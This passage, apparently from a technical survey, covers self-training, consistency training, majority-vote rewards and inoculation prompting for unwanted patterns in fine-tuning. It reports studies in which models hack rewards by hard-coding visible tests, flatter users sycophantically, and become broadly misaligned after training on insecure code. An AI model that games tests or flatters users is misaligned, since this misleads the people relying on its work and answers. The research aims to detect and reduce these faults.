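Contamination doesn't seem to explain all the gains from random rewards. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but that predictability alone does not improve its accuracy. They propose instead that random rewards do harm when they go to wrong answers or are withheld from right ones, and that the total harm is smaller for a model that is already strong. This explanation allows gains on uncontaminated problems.

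A later experiment suggests that account is incomplete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its initial training and one from a little later, on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. The results still differed, even though both versions had the same number of rewarded wrong answers, so the difference had to come from the models themselves.

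The explanations remain in dispute, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, but the studies agree on enough to change how developers should test a reward. On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a correct reward raises accuracy only 7.7 points more than training it with a random one, so a 20-point gain there does not show that a new reward measures anything. A fair test includes a random reward as a control, uses problems newer than the model and covers more than one family of models.

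Finding flaws in a reward also requires testing it with different models. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size. An agent can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the behaviour that triggers the flaw. A reward that works with one model may therefore fail with a more capable one.

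## Systems that train on their own outputs

Correct labels and human comparisons are expensive, while unlabelled examples are often plentiful. *Self-training* uses these examples by training a system on labels, scores or answers it produced itself. Such a label is called a *pseudo-label* and is used in training as if it were correct. The simplest form of reject inference is self-training, because the lender's own model supplies the missing outcomes. In that example the added labels did not change the estimate, but self-training can also weaken or strengthen a shortcut.

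### The loop

The usual procedure, as Jain, Tsipras and Mądry describe it in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021), has four steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Use the model to label new examples.
3. Keep the labels to which the model gives the highest probability.
4. Retrain with the kept labels added, then return to step 2 and keep a larger share, until every new example has a label.

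Suppose the bank's model weighs each fact by the odds that it matches the label in the training data. In the original 1,000 loans, those odds are 19 to 1 for the channel and 9 to 1 for the debt reading, so when the two disagree, the model follows the channel, by odds of 2.1 to 1. The bank then adds 1,000 loans from the new branch, where the channel is unrelated to default and nobody knows the outcomes yet. The loop keeps the labels with a probability of at least 80%, retrains the model, and then labels the rest.

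The two facts agree in 500 of the new loans. The loop keeps those labels immediately, but they fit both rules and so don't help distinguish between them. The other 500 loans are counterexamples to the broker rule. The model gives its answers on these a probability of only 68%, so the loop leaves them until the second round, when the model labels them by channel and gets every one wrong. After retraining, the odds in favour of the channel are 17 to 1.

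Now suppose that half the readings, in both the old and new records, come from bank statements and are right 99% of the time. When one of these readings contradicts the channel, the model assigns 84% probability to the label the reading indicates, which is high enough for the loop to keep that label in the first round. The 250 loans of this kind are counterexamples that help lower the channel's odds from 19 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The retrained model then also follows the ordinary readings when they contradict the channel, and its accuracy at the new branch rises from about 75% to 95%.

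The table shows which fact takes precedence when the channel contradicts an ordinary reading. In the last row, the new loans come from the old branches, where the channel still matches the outcome 95% of the time.

| Readings and new loans | Start | After the confident labels | After all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary, new branch | Channel, 2.1 to 1 | Channel, 2.1 to 1 | Channel, 17 to 1 |
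| Half from statements, new branch | Channel, 2.1 to 1 | Reading, 2.9 to 1 | Reading, 7.2 to 1 |
| Half from statements, old branches | Channel, 2.1 to 1 | Channel, 1.3 to 1 | Channel, 3.3 to 1 |

So in this example, the loop removes the shortcut only if the new data break the correlation and the starting model is already both correct and confident on some of the counterexamples.

### When the new data lack the correlation

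Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, proved a result of this kind for linear models. They studied a version of self-training that relabels the new data after every small training step. It amounts to minimising

$$L(w) = E\big[e^{-|w\cdot x|}\big]$$

on the new data, where $w\cdot x$ is the model's score and the weights $w$ have a fixed total size. The formula contains no labels. It is low when scores lie far from zero, which means that the model is confident, rightly or wrongly.

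Minimising the loss can remove a spurious feature, even though the formula has no term for one. Suppose the intended feature contributes 3 to an example's score, and the spurious feature adds or subtracts 1 at random. The score is then 4 or 2, and the average loss is 0.077. Without the spurious feature, the score is always 3 and the loss is 0.050, so training lowers the spurious feature's weight. But if the intended feature contributes nothing, the spurious feature moves the score from 0 to 1 or −1 and cuts the loss from 1 to 0.37, so training raises the spurious feature's weight.

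The outcome therefore depends on how many examples are of each kind, and the theorem needs conditions that keep the uncertain ones from dominating:

- In the new data, the spurious feature is random noise, unrelated to the label and to the intended feature.
- The intended feature divides the examples into well-separated clusters, and each cluster has a smooth spread. If nearly all examples had extreme scores and a few sat at zero, the extreme ones would produce almost no gradient, and the few uncertain ones would push the model towards the spurious feature.
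- The starting model is already fairly accurate on the new data and relies only moderately on the spurious feature.

Under these conditions, the weight on the spurious feature quickly shrinks towards zero, with each tenfold reduction taking about the same number of steps.

Chen and colleagues then tried the method on neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One task was to predict gender from photographs of faces. Hair colour matched gender perfectly in the labelled photographs but not in the new ones. The other tasks used coloured digits, where colour predicted the class only in the labelled images.

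| Task | Accuracy on new data before | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81% | 88% |
| Digits in two classes | 94% | 96% |
| Digits in ten classes, colour matched 95% of the time | 82% | 91% |
| Digits in ten classes, colour matched 97% of the time | 72% | 67% |

The last two rows differ only in how closely colour followed the digit in the labelled images. Two percentage points were enough to turn a nine-point gain into a five-point drop. Designers can't tell from unlabelled data which result they will get, because the loss falls in both cases.

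### Two models that use different features

Jain and colleagues used a similar task with faces, in which all the women in the labelled photographs were blond and none of the men were. They compared a standard network with two restricted ones. One received only the outlines in each photograph, so it couldn't use hair colour. The other could process only small patches at a time, which made it depend on texture and colour.

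They also tried *co-training*. Two models label the new photographs, and both then train on a shared pool of each model's most confident labels. When the models disagree about a photograph, it can enter the pool twice with different labels. The table gives test accuracy for both methods, first with new photographs in which hair colour was unrelated to gender, then with new photographs in which the two were perfectly correlated, as in the labelled ones.

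| Model | Labelled data only | New data without the correlation | New data with the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, self-training | 67.07% | 71.57% | 73.32% |
| Outline, self-training | 80.90% | 85.73% | 80.47% |
| Patch, self-training | 69.35% | 64.89% | 69.21% |
| Outline, co-trained with patch | 80.90% | 89.64% | 82.17% |
| Patch, co-trained with outline | 69.35% | 91.44% | 76.52% |

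Self-training made the patch model worse when the new photographs lacked the correlation between hair colour and gender, although these photographs should have helped it. The model labelled them by hair colour, so it labelled many dark-haired women as men, and retraining on those labels suppressed whatever else it had learned. When the new photographs shared the correlation, hair colour gave the right labels, and self-training only added more examples of the same kind.

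That account doesn't fit the standard network, which gained six points from photographs that contained the correlation. Jain and colleagues don't explain the gain, and a fresh network trained on the same pseudo-labels reached only 69.13%. The standard network also improved on the photographs without the correlation, although it started at 67%, below the level at which Chen and colleagues' digit classifier got worse. The two studies used different tasks and different forms of the loop, so there is no single starting accuracy above which self-training becomes safe.

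Co-training helped the patch model in both settings. With the correlated photographs, the outline model's mistakes were unexpectedly useful. It sometimes labelled a blond woman as a man, which contradicts the rule based on hair colour. These wrong labels raised the patch model from 69.35% to 76.52%. Real counterexamples helped far more, and the same pair of models reached about 90% when the new photographs lacked the correlation.

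The benefit of co-training depends on the two models making different errors. On an ordinary image task with 1,000 labels and no planted shortcut, Jain and colleagues co-trained two standard networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A final network trained on the two networks' pooled labels scored 65.1%, hardly better than the 64.0% from self-training. When they instead co-trained an outline model and a patch model, the final network scored 74.3%.

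Jain and colleagues chose the outline model knowing that the planted shortcut was a colour. Without that knowledge, designers could easily pick two views that both contain the spurious feature. The bank could train one model on debts and income and another on repayment history, but if brokers fill in both parts of the form, each model might still learn to recognise a broker's application.

### Consistency training in language models

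Language models can write their own training text, and developers often use *consistency training*, which trains a model to give similar outputs for related prompts or across repeated samples. Agreement is easy to measure without knowing the correct answer, but a model can consistently give wrong answers.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven such methods on 108 models with known faults. The models were copies of seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have one fault: sycophancy, reward hacking, a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews, or emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad example. The study measured whether each method made the fault more or less common.

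Five of the methods produce pseudo-labels. Depending on the method, the model trains on the most probable of three sampled answers, the answer that a separate ranking model puts first, answers that agree across different formats, its own revision of a draft, or an answer with its own score attached. The other two methods pair a plain prompt with one that contains a misleading cue, such as a user's mistaken solution. One trains the model to produce the same output for both prompts, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations.

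Africa and Mani also proved a condition under which selecting high-scoring answers makes a fault more common. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the best-scoring of $k$ independent samples shows the fault at least as often as a single sample, and the rate never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never rises as the score rises, selection has the opposite effect.

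For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers flatter the user against 20% of the low-scoring ones. A single sample is sycophantic 40% of the time. The best of three scores low only when all three do, which happens one time in eight, so it is sycophantic in

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 60\% + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 20\% = 55\%$$

of cases. If the two rates were swapped, selection would lower the figure from 40% to 25%, and if they were equal it would change nothing.

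The table shows the share of runs across all methods in which the fault became less common. It also shows the average change, in percentage points, for the two methods that use paired prompts.

| Fault | Runs with a reduction | Same output | Same activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
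| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The five methods that produce pseudo-labels hardly changed the spurious correlation, with an average change below four points. The two methods that use paired prompts changed it more, in opposite directions, but neither result was statistically significant. The pseudo-label result fits the loan example, in which a model that uses the shortcut produces pseudo-labels that contain nothing to contradict the shortcut.

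The theorem explains little of the remaining results. In most cases $\eta$ varied by less than ten points from the lowest scores to the highest. On one model with reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer did about as well as selecting among up to 16. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effects to the overall difference between the pseudo-labels and the model's usual answers, though they don't claim to have fully explained the cause.

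Sycophancy may be an exception. Training models on their own single most likely answers, with no scoring or revision, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points but barely changed sycophancy. Sycophancy rose by 7.8 points when the model revised its drafts, so something in the scoring and revising seems to favour agreement with the user.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one answer to the next and reinforces faults that stay the same. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, while reward hacking took many forms. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and reward hacking increased in exploratory runs on the 70-billion-parameter models.

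The effect of consistency training on sycophancy also depends on the starting model. In Llama models without instruction training, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average, while in versions already trained with human feedback the average change was −0.2 points. Earlier work found that the method that matches activations reduced sycophancy. The models in that work usually gave honest answers to the plain prompts, so making their answers consistent spread the honest behaviour. In the new study, the answers to plain prompts were often already sycophantic.

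### Rewards from the majority answer

Reinforcement learning can also use rewards based on a model's own judgement, which do not require a known solution. With a *majority-vote reward*, the model answers a problem several times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most frequent one. A *self-certainty reward* is higher for answers to which the model assigns high confidence.

Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times, giving 12 seven times, 15 five times and other answers four times. If the correct answer is 15, rewarding the majority answer reinforces 12 and makes 15 less likely. From this problem alone, one would expect training only to make the model's most common answer more frequent.

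Rewards based on a model's own votes can bring large gains. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a run in which such rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Random rewards also raised the model's accuracy on the same test by more than 20 points, so the result is weak evidence that the votes taught it mathematics.

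A model could exploit this reward by giving the same answer to every problem, because that answer would win every vote. Wilson and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 and 2026 in which training on self-generated rewards first improved a model and then made it collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also cites one of these studies, by Shafayat and colleagues, for reward hacking and collapse after prolonged training.

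Wilson and colleagues saw a milder form of the same drift in their own experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with correct answers and once with votes. The gap between the share of answers that won the vote and the share that were correct grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in the run with votes, but stayed at 9 to 10 in the run with correct answers.

Rahman and colleagues found that self-supervised rewards improved Qwen models in mathematics and science, subjects on which they had trained heavily, but did not improve Llama models. They argue that earlier training, not model family, explains the difference. To test this, they gave a small Llama model further training on mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on solutions with the reasoning written out. The model then improved under the rewards that had failed before. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone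 did not have this effect.

### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

Wilson and colleagues explain the gains by looking at the whole batch. Training adds up the gradients from, say, 256 problems and updates the model once. In their measurements, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong majority answer had little effect even on its own problem. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

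What matters is whether the errors add up. Suppose each of $B$ problems contributes a push of size $a$ in a shared, useful direction, and each wrong vote adds an error of size $b$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the votes is wrong and their errors point in unrelated directions, the errors partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of their number. Relative to the useful part, it is about

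$$\frac{b\sqrt{\varepsilon B}}{aB} = \frac{b}{a}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{B}}$$

If all the errors point the same way, the ratio is $\frac{b}{a}\varepsilon$, and a larger batch doesn't reduce it. With $b = 5a$, 30% wrong votes and 256 problems, unrelated errors come to 17% of the useful part, while errors that point the same way come to 150%.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the correct rewards, either at random or by a length rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. They then estimated how well the resulting update agreed with the correct one. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the resulting update points away from the correct one. Values slightly above 1 reflect sampling error.

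| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority votes behaved like the random flips. Their agreement with the correct update was within sampling error of 1 on all five models tested. For a self-certainty reward, agreement was only 0.90 on the model in the table, because the reward favours the same kind of answer on every problem. Correcting for length raised this to 0.97, but the corrected reward reached only 0.76–0.79 agreement on two Llama models.

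Shortcuts produce the harmful kind of error because a model that relies on a spurious feature makes the same mistake on every counterexample, as the bank's model did when it labelled 500 loans by channel. Majority votes may therefore substitute reasonably well for correct answers when a model's errors are scattered, as they seem to be in mathematics, but poorly when the model has learned a widespread misconception.

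Even when errors are scattered, training on majority votes works less well over a full run than training on correct answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct answers. The accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers, so voting mainly taught the model to give its majority answer more reliably. Voting also spread some correct reasoning between problems. The majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hard test problems where the original model's majority was wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

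The errors from successive steps also shared a slight common direction, so they accumulate a little faster than random noise would. Wilson and colleagues could follow this over only nine steps and trained only one model, so their results don't rule out the collapse that others have reported in longer runs.

### Signals from outside the loop

Fresh labels are the most direct way to correct a shortcut. In the loan example with ordinary readings, 1,000 pseudo-labels from the new branch made the shortcut stronger. True outcomes for just over 125 of those loans, chosen at random, would have been enough to make the model follow the reading instead. If the bank looked up only loans where the reading and the shortcut disagree, it would need 63. A confidence filter leaves these loans until last, so a designer who can get a few true labels should get them for the examples the filter holds back.

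Changed data take less work to collect because nobody has to label them, and they can come from a new branch, hospital or period. They supply counterexamples without correct labels, so Chen and colleagues' method needs a good starting model. An independent view of the data can make up for a weaker starting model, as the outline model did for the patch model, provided at least one view lacks the spurious feature.

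A verifier, such as a program that runs code or compares an answer with a known solution, can judge as many answers as the model produces, so it suits long training runs better than human labels. But verifiers exist mainly for mathematics and code, and they too can check a proxy. For example, a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs the tests leave out. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

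Designers also need to keep some true labels out of training, because confidence, agreement and the share of votes for the winning answer can all rise while accuracy falls. When the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' digit classifier dropped from 72% to 67%, the drop was visible only on labelled test images.

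## Training instructions that account for an unwanted pattern

A language model fine-tuned on written answers learns to imitate whatever those answers have in common. If every correct math solution in a dataset also flatters the user, the model learns to flatter as well as to solve problems, and removing the flattering examples would leave nothing to train on. Developers can instead keep the examples and add an instruction to flatter the user to the training prompts. The flattery is then a response to the instruction, so training does less to make the model flatter users when it isn't told to.

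### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on narrow data can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In a 2025 experiment described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from narrow harmful training data to broad misbehaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

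Training a model on bad advice can also make it misaligned in other ways. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on 18,447 conversations that gave risky advice about money, medicine and extreme sports. Without a countermeasure, 49% of the model's answers to new questions in those areas were misaligned. On six tests of other behaviour, including deception and compliance with harmful requests, the misalignment rate averaged 41%.

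A control in the 2025 experiment suggests that insecure code alone does not cause the spread. The assistant's answers were the same, but the users requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment on the original tests.

### How curation ties a persona to a task

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation that the dataset's curator creates. The curator's intention determines both the task, such as writing insecure code, and the persona (the kind of speaker the answers seem to come from), so no example shows the task without the persona.

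They describe a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over personas $p$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers either as a reckless persona, which gives dangerous advice 80% of the time, or as a careful one, which never does. If the reckless persona produces 1% of answers before fine-tuning, 0.8% of answers are dangerous. If fine-tuning on insecure code raises its share to 30%, the figure rises to 24%, for questions about medicine as well as code. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the reckless persona's share rises for every prompt because every training example pushes it up.

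They describe the control as a change in how the curators generated the code, but according to Dubiński and colleagues the code was the same and only the users' requests differed. So the code alone can't determine the persona. The same insecure code implies a helpful speaker when the user asked for it and a malicious one when the speaker slips it in unasked.

### Removing the shared direction

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also propose a way to find the persona without labels and keep fine-tuning from strengthening it. The method works with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a correction $\Delta W$ to each of many weight matrices. Each correction is a sum of simple patterns, and each pattern adds one direction $u$ to a layer's output in proportion to the input's component along one direction $v$.

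The method assumes that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. It also assumes that the persona's push is strong, because the original model assigns a low probability to that persona appearing with the task. Suppose 100 examples cover ten topics equally. Each example pushes the weights one unit in the persona's direction and one unit in its topic's direction, and all these directions are at right angles. The pushes add up to 100 units for the persona and 10 for each topic, so the persona is the largest pattern in the correction. If all the examples covered a single topic, both totals would be 100 and the method couldn't distinguish the persona from the topic.

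The algorithm, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each correction, find the largest pattern $uv^\top$ (its top singular vectors), then discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing from each gradient $g$ the part that lies along that pattern:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

The term in angle brackets measures how far the gradient pushes along the pattern. Stage 3 blocks only new movement in that direction and leaves whatever the original model already represented there. Earlier methods delete the direction from the model's internal activations, which can also remove information the task needs. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the projection removes nearly all of the persona's push and at most a share on the order of $1/\sqrt{r}$ of the task's push, where $r$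 is the number of directions the task covers.

They tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter coding model and, for the other two datasets, on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model.

| Training data | Unwanted change: ordinary / GRASP | Task score: ordinary / GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 59.1% / 0.0% misaligned answers | 93.9% / 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.5% / 0.6% misaligned answers | 2.28 / 2.28 out of 5 |
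| Right-leaning financial posts | 47.3% / 39.7% right-leaning answers on other topics | 0.77 / 0.99 out of 5 |

The first result is the strongest, although most of the 59.1% came from incoherent answers, and the ordinary model's rate was 4.0% without them. A variant that used labelled examples to find the persona did well after one pass through the data. After two passes, its misalignment had risen again, to 9.8%, while GRASP's stayed at zero. The medical result is based on a drop from roughly 20 misaligned answers to about five.

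The financial dataset had 3,407 Reddit documents, 70% of them right-leaning. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time on subjects such as immigration and healthcare, so GRASP prevented more than half of the drift. The original model scored 1.69 on financial content, but fine-tuning on these posts made its financial advice much worse, and GRASP recovered only part of the loss.

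Someone also has to judge whether the largest pattern is unwanted, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a dataset is meant to teach a model to answer in French, the largest pattern might be the use of French, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

### Inoculation prompting

The insecure-code control points to a simpler method, because changing the request was enough to change what the model learned from the same answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general procedure. An *inoculation prompt* is an instruction, added in training only, that asks for the unwanted behaviour the data contain. The procedure has five steps:

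1. Identify the unwanted behaviour and write several instructions that ask for it.
2. Try each instruction on the model before training, and choose the one that produces the behaviour most often.
3. Insert that instruction into every training prompt $x$, giving $x'$, and leave the answer $y$ unchanged.
4. Fine-tune the model on the pairs $(x', y)$.
5. Use the model without the instruction, or with one that asks for the opposite behaviour.

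Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### The restaurant reviews

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a shortcut much like the broker rule. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt included the review and tags for the subjects it mentioned, such as food or ambiance. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this relation in the test reviews, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

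The inoculation prompts described the shortcut explicitly, for example by stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. The best of six prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Even the worst did substantially better than the main alternative, which leaves training unchanged and adds a corrective instruction at test time. In a second version, food predicted the rating and the prompts had no tags, which made the shortcut less obvious. Inoculation again did better than the alternatives.

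The training reviews contained no counterexamples, so designers could not have balanced or reweighted the groups. The inoculation prompt names the spurious feature in one sentence for the whole dataset, so individual examples don't need labels. The prompt has to name the right feature, because instructions that substituted food or shoe size for ambiance did much worse. Precise descriptions of the shortcut also worked better than vague ones.

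### Code, mathematics and online arguments

The other three settings involved unwanted behaviour rather than a spurious input feature. In the first, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B, a model without instruction training, on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to the one visible test, a form of reward hacking. They counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than the original model, even though every training solution was a hack. The researchers suggest that the model still learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

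The sycophancy experiment trained Gemma 2B Instruct on greatest common divisor problems. In the training data, the user always proposed a correct solution, and the answer praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through it. Most training prompts that said the user was correct made the model less likely to confirm wrong solutions after training, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but mostly didn't reduce false agreement. The model seems to have learned praise and agreement as separate behaviors, so each needed its own instruction.

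The last setting used persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Four of five inoculation prompts lowered the harassment score, and strongly worded requests for a mean reply worked better than mild ones. Persuasiveness scores rose slightly, but they came from a language model that may simply rate polite replies as more persuasive.

### Why asking for a behaviour can suppress it

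Suppose a training answer opens with praise and then solves a problem. The model gives the praise a probability of 5% without an instruction and 90% with an instruction to praise the user. The logistic loss pushes the model towards each part of the answer in proportion to the probability the model gives to the alternative, so the instruction reduces the push towards praise from 0.95 to 0.10. If the instruction leaves the probability of the correct solution at 50%, the push towards that solution stays at 0.5. Training would then teach the solution as strongly as before but the praise much less strongly.

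To the extent that the model still learns to praise users, it can learn to do so only when the instruction appears, because every training example includes that instruction. In the persona account, the instruction already makes the unwanted persona likely during training, so the examples do less to make that persona more likely in other conversations.

If the first effect matters, instructions that produce the behaviour more often before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found positive correlations of 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and reward hacking in Mixtral, another language model. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The comparisons also included neutral and unrelated instructions, so part of each correlation reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant instructions.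 The heuristic is therefore more useful for ruling out poor instructions than for choosing among good ones.

The Qwen coding experiment does not fit the simple calculation. None of the instructions made the original model hack, probably because it had not learned to follow instructions, yet inoculation still worked. It may have worked because the model learned to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning, after which the instruction began to account for the hacks.

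### Correct answers that still taught hacking

If a matching instruction can keep a model from learning a habit, removing that instruction should make the habit easier to learn. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that this can happen even when every final answer is right. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a solution could pass every test only by treating that one as a special case. When they encouraged the model to do this in an instruction, it did so in 28% of its answers.

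To keep only honest solutions, the researchers drew ten answers for each problem and selected ones that an automatic judge did not classify as hacks. They then inspected the dataset by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, leaving 146 examples. The model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind when they fine-tuned it on these examples without the instruction, but less often when they kept the instruction in the training prompts.

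The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out an incorrect test in 20%. The filter checked only the final code, so training also reinforced this attention to the tests. Without the instruction, nothing in the prompt explained this attention.

The same examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, but training with the instruction reduced it more. These results make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from hidden patterns that only the model that wrote the data can pick up. A direct test would be to train on the code without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it. The researchers say that their procedure is almost certainly not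 why leading models hack today.

Developers can also apply this principle through *recontextualisation*, which Azarbal describes as generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then training the model on those answers under prompts that tolerate it.

### Where inoculation falls short

Inoculation prompting requires developers to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and small changes in wording can greatly change how well it works. In the mathematics setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In two settings, Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour when asked for it.

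The method can also suppress wanted behaviour. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, inoculating against playfulness kept a model from learning empathy. If an instruction also makes a wanted trait more likely, the model has less left to learn about that trait from training, and what it does learn may depend on the instruction.

Unwanted behaviour can also return in some contexts after the instruction is removed. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculated models that looked safe on standard questions and found misalignment when prompts resembled the training instruction in form, even if their meaning was harmless. They call this *conditional misalignment*. GPT-4.1 trained on the control data, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching, was almost never misaligned on ordinary prompts but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on prompts that resembled the training data. These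 results qualify the persona account, because a model can apparently learn to adopt a persona in only some contexts.

Other remedies can also leave a model misaligned on prompts that resemble its training data. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, its misalignment rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. On prompts resembling the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Training on harmless answers afterwards worked better, and the rate on such prompts was 0.41% after 10,000 of those answers.

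Conditional misalignment may be weaker when a model trains on answers it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning. When given the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of questions after training on its own answers, and to 21.6% after training on another model's. Under other prompts, training on its own answers removed the misalignment. In a similar test, a Qwen model did not benefit from training on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced conditional misalignment but did not eliminate it.

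### Inoculating only some of the examples

If every training example includes an inoculation prompt, an instruction that requests the unwanted trait, no example shows how the model should behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *stratified inoculation*. The method identifies a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and pairs them with varied prompts that do not request the unwanted trait. All other examples receive the inoculation prompt. The clean examples are counterexamples to the link between the two traits, and the prompts mark the contexts in which each pattern belongs.

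In the main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the dataset, but the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of the training positions. They tested six combinations of traits on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One model learned to answer in French from answers written entirely in capitals, and another learned technical vocabulary from harmful financial advice.

Stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation in all six cases and preserved more of the wanted trait on average. It also lowered emergent misalignment in all three cases involving harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the gain, since ordinary inoculation with the same repetition did worse. But across a wide range of prompts, the unwanted trait still appeared more often than after training on a full set of clean examples.

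With repetition, a small clean set kept unwanted behaviour about as rare as when distinct clean examples made up 25% or 50% of the dataset. Putting bad examples in the clean set substantially increased the unwanted trait, while wrongly inoculating clean examples did little harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when developers are unsure about an example. However, the experiments introduced these errors at random, whereas a real filter might repeatedly miss the same subtle kind of bad example.

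A model trained with stratified inoculation can still produce the unwanted behaviour when someone asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this tendency by replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted trait fell roughly in proportion to the share of bad answers replaced.

### Labels that users cannot type

Two other groups replaced the English instruction with a new token, a unit of text not already in the model's vocabulary. The token has no meaning at first, so it cannot account for the unwanted pattern until the model learns what it stands for.

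O'Brien and colleagues gave the new token its meaning during *midtraining*, a stage between a model's initial training and its fine-tuning. They trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a special context named by the new token. They then fine-tuned the model on the risky advice with that token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. Misalignment fell from 49% to 21% on the subjects of the advice and from 41% to 17% on other subjects. Without the midtraining, the same prompt did not help.

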